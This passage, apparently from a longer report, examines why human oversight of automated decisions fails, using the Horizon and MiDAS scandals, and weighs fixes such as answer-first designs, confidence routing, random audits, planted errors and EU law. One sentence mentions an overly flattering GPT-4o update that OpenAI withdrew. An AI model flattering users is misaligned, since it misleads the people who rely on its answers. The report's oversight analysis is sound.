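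Two public scandals, over the British Post Office's accounting software Horizon and Michigan's unemployment fraud detection system MiDAS, show where correction tends to fail. Both systems followed rules that programmers had written, so neither was a modern learning model. The scandals are still good evidence of how organisations treat complaints and how long it takes to reverse decisions, since these depend mostly on people and institutions. They are weaker evidence about repairing the software itself, which is harder with a learned model.

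### Missing money at the Post Office

Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of post office branches across Britain. When a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster, who was usually self-employed, to pay the difference. If Horizon's figure was wrong, the sub-postmaster had to pay for a shortfall that did not exist.

Sub-postmasters had almost no choice but to depend on Horizon. They could not run a branch without it, and they could not see enough of the central records to check a shortfall. The High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* (2019) that they could not dispute a shortfall in Horizon either. They had to pay it or accept it as a debt before starting a new accounting period, and raise any disagreement with a helpline.

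Sub-postmasters noticed the errors quickly, but the Post Office did not believe them. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office dismissed its independent investigators, Second Sight, in 2015. The Post Office also spent more than £100 million trying to prevent sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon had caused the shortfalls.

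According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The average rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. The new software might have been creating false shortfalls, or it might have been exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden. Nobody could tell which from the numbers alone, but the increase was a good reason to find out where the money had gone.

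Some Post Office and Fujitsu staff knew about particular faults. In 2010, they discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. According to meeting notes that later became public, news of the bug could damage confidence in Horizon and affect legal cases in which branches disputed its figures. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that Horizon had been far from robust in its first decade and that bugs had caused shortfalls.

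### Computers that courts presume reliable

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, explains that the prosecution used to have to show that the computer was operating properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the Ministry of Justice dates the present rule from 2000.

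The Law Commission had recommended the repeal, reasoning that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Horizon's errors were often hard to notice and caused by the system itself. A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records containing that evidence, and the Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions.

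Even very reliable software can be a weak basis for a conviction, because prosecutors pick out the cases in which it reports a problem. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software gets 99.99% of the balances right. About 14 of the 144,000 balances each year will be wrong. If all 14 show false shortfalls, and real thefts cause another 30, almost a third of the 44 shortfalls are software errors. A court that hears only that the software is 99.99% reliable would badly underestimate the chance that the defendant is innocent.

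The government began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026, a minister said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. On 10 March, the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption. If a party reasonably challenged computer evidence, the amendment would have required the court to be satisfied that it was reliable before admitting it.

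Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment to abolish the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, said he had the impression that the minister was determined to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. But the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, contain nothing on the reliability of computer evidence. The presumption therefore remains in force despite the scandal.

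Reform is difficult mainly because almost every trial now involves computer evidence, and proving that every phone record is reliable could slow the courts badly. Arbuthnot replied that criminal courts still function in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols. The amendment would also have admitted evidence that nobody challenged, which answers much of the objection.

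A different rule might not have protected the sub-postmasters. Fujitsu staff testified for the prosecution that Horizon worked, and some courts would probably have accepted their testimony as proof. In Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could show that a system had made a mistake without proper access to it. Moving the burden of proof helps defendants most if they can also see the fault records.

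### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between information from claimants and employers. According to the allegations summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), it sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire through online accounts that many of them no longer used, and recorded a finding of fraud if they did not reply within ten days. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

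According to Government Technology, MiDAS made fraud findings without human involvement until 7 August 2015, in cases dating back to 2007. MiDAS flagged 53,633 fraud cases in this period, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed 22,427 of the findings the software had made alone and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong.

WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports on a wider review that year, in which the agency examined more than 62,000 cases where people had been penalized for fraud and had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them and agreed to refund $20.8 million. Government Technology describes the error rate as lower, but still significant, in cases with some human involvement.

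The 93% covers only MiDAS's fraud findings, and a reversal may mean only that the agency lacked evidence of fraud. Even so, an agency that cannot support nine out of ten accusations should not make them automatically.

People could contest an accusation only if they knew about it. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given adequate notice in 2014, so some people could not appeal in time. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people did appeal were upheld. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the appealed findings were not a fair sample, but the result should have been enough to make the agency stop and check.

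By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of various kinds were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). An advocate complained that people took time off work and travelled to hearings before learning that their cases had been dismissed. Dismissing a case without a hearing ended it for the claimant but was unlikely to reveal why the software had accused them.

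The Associated Press (2017) counted at least five state audits critical of the Michigan agency between 2011 and January 2017. The state agreed to extensive reforms in 2017 but did not replace MiDAS for years. Bridge Michigan later reported a $78 million contract for a new system, which would take two years to put into operation.

### Reversing decisions one at a time

Courts had overturned only about 100 of the Horizon convictions by early 2024, more than four years after the High Court's ruling. Each appeal needed its own lawyers, documents and hearing. Parliament then passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions together on 24 May 2024. Ministers accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money. That risk seems reasonable, because the records that might have shown who had stolen were often unreliable or gone.

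Even an Act of Parliament did not cover the cases of about 100 sub-postmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had separately prosecuted for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that reviews of those cases were still delayed in July 2026.

Another group had used Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman convicted in that case had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

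Compensation can also fall well short of the harm. Michigan's $20.8 million comes to about $470 per reversed case. Many people had presumably paid little or nothing before the reversal, but a refund would not make up for a bankruptcy or a lost home.

### No faulty line to repair

Once Fujitsu's programmers had traced a bug, they could change the code that caused it, but a learned model usually has no single faulty line. If it rejects too many claims from people who have recently moved house, the cause may be spread across many weights that also affect other claims. Developers can add a fixed rule that sends such claims to staff. The rule is quick to add and predictable, but it covers only the problem they know about.

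Researchers have tried to change single facts directly in a language model's weights. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that these changes often failed to carry over to related facts. A model corrected to place a company's head office in Madrid might still give the wrong country. The models tested are now old, but a correct answer to one question still does not prove that the error is gone.

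Retraining with better examples can correct a wider range of cases, but because the inputs are entangled, it can also change decisions that were right. Suppose retraining lowers the claims office's errors from 40 a day to 30. The new model might correct 25 of the old errors but give 15 other people a day a wrong recommendation where the old model would have given a right one. The reviewers also have no experience of the new errors. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that an update could make the AI more accurate and still make people working with it do worse, because it failed in cases where they had learned to trust it.

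Many organisations rent their models and do not control the updates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Critics pointed out that the model's usual answers might have changed without any loss of ability. Either way, an organisation using the model would have received different answers to the same question. If the supplier has since withdrawn the March version, the organisation may be unable to reproduce a disputed decision and find out what caused it.

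Repairing the model does not correct wrong outputs that have already spread, such as a false refusal recorded in the shared fraud register. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes an auditable chain that follows information from its source through decisions and actions to the new data they create. An office without such a record can correct its own file but may not know who else has a copy.

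Copies of errors can also end up in training data. The claims office lets through about 36 wrong recommendations a day, or 9,000 in a year of 250 working days. If it retrains its model on that year's decisions, those 9,000 errors will be among the 500,000 decisions it uses as correct examples. The new model may then learn the mistakes that the office is trying to remove.

### The moral crumple zone

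Correction starts with someone reporting the error, and operators may have good reason not to, since they may be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

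One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they reacted wrongly. Elish argued that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

The sub-postmasters were in a similar position, but reporting a shortfall could also mean accepting a debt. Some paid from their savings instead. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong, and courts convicted them of false accounting. Both responses hid the fault from anyone who might have seen a pattern. If a bug affects 60 branches, the helpline gets 54 complaints when nine in ten report it but only six when one in ten does, and six complaints are easy to dismiss as the result of carelessness.

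A claims reviewer who discovers that they approved a wrong refusal last month can't report the error without reporting themselves, because their name is on the file. It was fair to blame the lawyer in the *Flycatcher* case for not looking up his citations, because he could have done so, but blame is misplaced when an operator was forced to depend on the system.

### One repair for every office

Software does have an important advantage over people, because a programmer can repair a fault once and install the repair everywhere. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. If 100 caseworkers share a bad habit, a manager has to persuade each of them to change, and some will slip back. An organisation that has kept its records can also rerun old cases through the repaired system and list the decisions that change. Nobody can do that with caseworkers,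 who may not remember why they decided as they did.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder test of this argument. Its MCAS software, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The EDPS notes that poor training and limited information about the software made it hard for pilots to override. After the first crash, Boeing began work on a software change but maintained that pilots could handle the fault with an existing procedure, and airlines kept flying the aircraft. Regulators grounded it worldwide only after the second crash, which killed 157 people, and Boeing then changed the software for the whole fleet.

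Software also spreads a fault everywhere at once, so its advantage depends on how soon someone acts. Suppose a faulty rule affects 1% of the claims office's 2,000 daily claims, or 20 a day. A reviewer with a bad habit who gets 1% of 200 daily claims wrong makes 2 errors a day. The reviewer would take ten years to make 5,000 errors, and the software would make as many in one year. Repairing the rule in the first month would prevent most of the harm, but after ten years it would already have caused 50,000 errors. Ten years passed between Computer Weekly's first report on Horizon and the High Court's ruling on the system's bugs.

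## What reduces dependence and exposes errors

A reviewer in the claims office may approve a wrong refusal out of habit, for lack of time, or because nothing in the recommendation looks odd. A remedy for one cause may not help with the others. A warning about AI mistakes could help a reviewer who trusts the system too readily, but a reviewer with two minutes for a 20-minute check needs fewer cases, quicker checks or more time.

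### Answering before seeing the recommendation

An organisation can keep a recommendation from anchoring an operator's judgement by hiding it until the operator has recorded an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs on 199 people, who had to choose ingredient substitutions that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

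Later experiments suggest that a first answer gives only limited protection. In the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, participants judged each car before they saw the recommendation, and still gave up some correct judgements. No group saw the recommendations straight away, so the experiment can't show how many more they would have given up without judging first. People can also hold on to a first answer for too long. The Danish doctors diagnosed each patient before seeing the AI's prediction and then gave it too little weight, though they might have done so anyway.

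The main drawback of asking for a first answer is the time it takes. An independent answer to a claim takes 20 minutes, so the reviewers could give one for only 210 claims a day. In two minutes they could do little more than guess. If those guesses were right 80% of the time, they would contradict about 390 of the system's 1,960 correct recommendations every day, and reviewers who stuck to them would do more harm than good. Asking for a first answer makes most sense when the operator has time to work one out. Mitchell and colleagues mention that the recorded answers also provide an audit trail. A manager could use it to find out whether a reviewer ever reaches a different answer from the system's.

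### Warnings about AI errors

The easiest measure against automation bias is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors and sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. They sorted 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI system and then 25 without. The system was wrong about 10 of the 60. Those 10 all had the same fairly even mix of cells, but the right answer was still visible in the picture.

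In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of these samples. The error rate was 20% among students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% among those told neither. The two messages contain the same information, and chance could explain the difference between those two groups' error rates. Only the gap between 13% and 29% was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Students given no figure later estimated the system's error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true 17%. They had evidently noticed that it made mistakes, but many followed it anyway.

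The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Among 198 people, it lowered the error rate on the samples the AI had misjudged from about 30% to 17%. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning made almost no difference: the error rate was 32% with it and 35% without it. People who sorted the samples without AI made errors on only 4% of them, so the warning removed about a tenth of the extra errors people made with the AI.

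Vicente and Matute also measured errors after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of the samples it used to misjudge, compared with 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used it. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than the group without AI, so the researchers conclude that the warning helped people avoid repeating the AI's mistake in their own work. This evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not clearly differ from each other.

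A warning is easy to display, but it might make people reject good advice. These experiments could hardly have detected that effect, because most of the other samples were so easy that people rarely got them wrong, with or without a warning. In the claims office, a notice that 2% of recommendations are wrong would not help reviewers find the errors. They would have somewhere to look if they were warned that the system often misjudges historic houses, but the office would first have to discover that pattern.

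### Deciding which cases need a person

If reviewers have too many cases, the office can let the machine settle some of them alone. In the fact-checking experiment from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues worked out which ones. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and the AI (GPT-4o without internet access) gave each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true. The rule is to give a statement to a person if

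*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

where *V*(*x*) is the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they see the AI's probability. The right-hand side is how often one would be correct by simply following the AI.

The first estimate of *V* came from 1,501 people, who judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved accuracy a lot. When it gave 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the AI. By this rule, people should judge statements the AI gives a probability between 33% and 69%, and the AI should decide the rest.

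A second experiment, with 2,000 other people, compared this arrangement with several alternatives. The times below are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every statement | 73.3% | none |
| People decide every statement without the AI's prediction | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide every statement and see the AI's prediction | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
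| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its prediction | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people saved more than half of the human time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with having people decide everything with AI advice. Showing people the AI's prediction for the uncertain statements made no clear difference. An employer who wanted staff to keep exercising their own judgement could therefore hide the prediction with little loss, at least on a task like this one.

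The researchers also calculated that a computer combining people's estimates with the AI's in the best possible way would reach 75.3%, barely better than dividing the statements. This suggests that collecting people's views on every case adds little, but these participants had already seen the AI's prediction, so the result doesn't fully test the effect of asking people for their answer first.

GPT-4o is an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. The newer model correctly judged 86.4% of the statements on its own. The best division of work between the model and people would send 13.9% of the statements to people and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people decide every statement with the model's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These are predictions based on how the earlier participants behaved. The answer key was also faulty or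 ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined.

On this task, people now have little to add to the best models. The participants were members of the public judging facts that the AI could look up. Experts with information the AI lacks may add more, as the radiologists did when they had the patient's clinical history.

How many cases people have to review also depends on how well the system's confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. In tests of READY, a method for routing cases by confidence, people had to review 39.2% of cases to reach 76% reliability under one rule and 29.6% under another. At 2,000 claims a day, the second rule would mean 192 fewer reviews, or 64 fewer hours of full checking. The claims office would still have 592 reviews a day, nearly three times what it can manage, and 76% reliability would be far too low for it.

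Routing has two other drawbacks. Nobody looks at the cases the machine settles alone, so its confident errors go undetected. Reviewers get the hardest cases, and if they see nothing else, they may lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like.

### Recommendations that are quick to check

The claims office can check only a tenth of its claims because checking a claim takes as long as deciding it. If each check took 5 minutes instead of 20, the reviewers could cover 840 claims a day and catch about 17 of the 40 errors.

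Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that an AI agent should state, for every important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that someone else can test. A recommendation on an insurance claim might read: "Refuse, because the policy excludes flood damage. Pay if an amendment restores flood cover, or if rain came through the roof before the river rose." A reviewer can look for an amendment and check the dates without working through the whole file. A language model could invent a false condition, but a reviewer might catch it by testing it, which is impossible when no condition is given.

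Lumbroso tried the idea on software projects, including one in which a recorded recommendation was later withdrawn under conditions it had stated. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, and they do not show that the method reduces errors. Experiments that Lumbroso cites provide better evidence. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether correct or incorrect, while sources they could check or inconsistencies they could notice helped them distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that showing people similar examples improved their decisions, but listing the weight of each feature did not. A claims reviewer might learn more from three comparable claims and how the office settled them than from a list of weights.

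This approach catches only errors covered by the conditions that the system lists. If the list leaves out the possibility that the system opened another customer's file, it won't prompt the reviewer to check the name.

A more thorough answer to opacity is to use a model simple enough for a person to follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One of her example models predicts a new arrest within two years for male defendants aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for any defendant with more than three. According to Rudin, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula. Anyone can apply them by hand, notice that a defendant's age is wrong in the file, or object to the use of age at all.

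Such a model does not necessarily help operators catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had more information to take in. Simple models are also poor substitutes for complex ones when the input is an image or free text. They may mainly benefit auditors and people who want to contest a decision, who have more time than the operator.

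### A random audit

None of these measures tells the office how many errors it still misses. To find out, it can choose claims at random, have reviewers decide them in full without seeing the recommendation, and compare the results. In one day, the 10 reviewers can do this for 210 claims. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, they will find about four errors. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

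√(0.02 × 0.98 / 210) ≈ 0.0097

or about one percentage point. A single day's audit could therefore easily give a figure anywhere between almost zero and 4%. After five such days and 1,050 checks, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

An audit that finds no errors still shows how high the error rate is likely to be at most. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 210 random checks is (1 − *p*)²¹⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is above about 1.4%. The office could then be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.4%, which would still allow up to about 28 errors a day. For *n* checks, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

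A very small audit is enough to expose a very inaccurate system. Michigan's state review concluded that 93% of the fraud findings the state's software made on its own were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 19 wrong findings. The agency could have discovered the problem within days of switching the software on.

An audit can also reveal that errors cluster in one group, if the office records each claim's type. In the earlier example, 30 of the 40 daily errors fell among 100 unusual claims. Five days of auditing would cover about 50 unusual claims and 1,000 ordinary ones, and would find about 15 errors in the unusual claims and 5 in the ordinary ones. Very rare faults are harder to find. If the system confuses two customers with the same surname once a day, 210 random checks a day would find one such case about every ten days.

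Reviewers can't review other claims while they audit, but this office would lose little, because two-minute reviews catch few errors and may add some. The office could also split each day's 210 checks between 50 random claims and the 160 claims where the system is least confident. If its confidence scores were as informative as in the earlier example, where 200 low-confidence claims contained 38 of the 40 errors, the 160 checks would catch about 30 errors and the random checks about one more. The random checks are still worth doing because they are the only way to discover that the system has started making errors on claims where it is confident.

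### Planted errors

An audit measures the system, but the office may also want to measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in AI output in the same way, and giving operators a break, different work or training when they miss too many.

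Planted errors can also help estimate the number of real ones. Suppose the office plants 200 wrong recommendations over a month and the reviewers catch 50, or 25%. If they also catch 10 real errors a day, there are probably about

10 / 0.25 = 40

real errors a day, of which 30 go through. This is much cheaper than deciding hundreds of claims in full, but it assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are so easy that reviewers catch half, the same calculation gives only 20 real errors a day, and the office will think its system is twice as good as it is. The safest source of realistic planted errors is the random audit, which supplies real ones.

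Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. The closest evidence is a 2007 study by Jeremy Wolfe's group, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again. This suggests that telling reviewers immediately whether they caught a planted error matters as much as planting it. However, reading claims differs from searching pictures, and Mitchell and colleagues propose the method for AI agents without testing it.

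The drawbacks are mostly organisational. Someone has to remove each planted error before it reaches a claimant, and reviewers may resent being tested in secret. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge staff. If pay or promotion depended on the results, reviewers would have a reason to learn what planted cases look like, and their scores would rise without their getting better at finding real errors.

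### Regular work without the system

Practising without the system can counter fading skills, but it has to include the thinking that the system usually does for operators. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A claims reviewer would similarly need to practise deciding what evidence to look for, by working through whole claims from the beginning.

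It is unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate seems to have dropped even though they still often worked without AI, so practice may help only if people also search more actively.

The office can get this practice from its random audit without adding work. With 50 random checks a day, each reviewer spends 100 minutes a day deciding five claims in full without seeing the recommendation. This keeps up their skills and measures the system's error rate.

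Skilled reviewers would still depend on the system. If it failed for a day, the 10 reviewers could decide 210 claims by hand, and the other 1,790 would wait. Only more staff, or an agreement with claimants that some decisions can wait, would reduce this dependence.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training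 and authority, and give them the support they need.

These duties address several of the conditions that force operators to depend on a system, especially the lack of power to refuse. They are vaguer about the means to check the system. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that overseers must catch. The clause on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, but most participants in the tissue-sample experiments knew that the system made mistakes, and many followed it anyway.

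The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as credit, hiring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An office that handles only property claims would probably fall outside the high-risk category, which covers life and health insurance. The Act also excludes military systems, which countries regulate through their own rules, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

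Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already applies, but only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Organisations could try to avoid it by having an employee sign off each decision, but the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 makes this harder. A bank had refused someone a loan, and that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the applicant's credit score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

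The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed them one, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

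The judgment is valuable because the Court considered how much a score influences decisions in practice, whatever the employee's formal role. But it did not specify how strong that influence has to be, so a bank might escape the rule by considering a few other factors. Article 22 also has exceptions that allow automated decisions. When the exception is a contract or consent, people have a right to human intervention, but the employee who intervenes may have the same score and no better means of checking it. Employers who let a machine decide alone when its confidence is high, as in the fact-checking experiment, would need one of these exceptions whenever the decisions significantly affect people.

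### Do oversight rules make systems safer?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, since they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The rules therefore provide little protection, but they let governments present a flawed system as safe because a person has the final say. They also shift the blame for errors from the officials and companies who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

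Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Much of the evidence supports his first claim. The claims office could truthfully announce that a person approves every decision, even though its reviewers catch 4 errors in 40. His second claim, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, is harder to test because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise human review. Some governments would probably have used the same systems without review, which might have been worse for the people affected.

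In the strongest reply, Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails and try to specify when it works. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. Their framework covers five things: whether the overseers have the right information; whether they can notice the relevant signs in it; whether they interpret those signs correctly; whether they have the authority, skill and willingness to act; and whether any intervention would work in the time available.

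The claims office fails on the second question because reviewers have two minutes to notice errors that take 20 minutes to find. Replacing the reviewers or warning them about automation bias would not change that. The random audit, a form of systemic oversight, would at least reveal how many errors they miss. Under the framework, compliance staff can also demand that developers retrain the system.

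Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two people were officially responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The researchers did these exercises on paper and did not measure whether the template prevented any harm. They also say that overseeing systems of several interacting AI models in real time may not be feasible.

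The framework answers Green's objection only if somebody enforces it. Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but a regulator could also ask for results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the error rate in a random audit. That would be close to the evidence Green wants from agencies. The two sides would then mainly disagree about systems for which nobody can provide such evidence, which Green would not let governments use. Such a ban is safer if existing decisions are reasonably good, but it would do harm where staff make more mistakes than the system would.

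Green's alternative also depends on institutions that act on what they learn. An audit protects people only if someone has the power to stop a system when it fails. State auditors repeatedly criticised Michigan's unemployment agency, but the agency kept its fraud-detection software for years.
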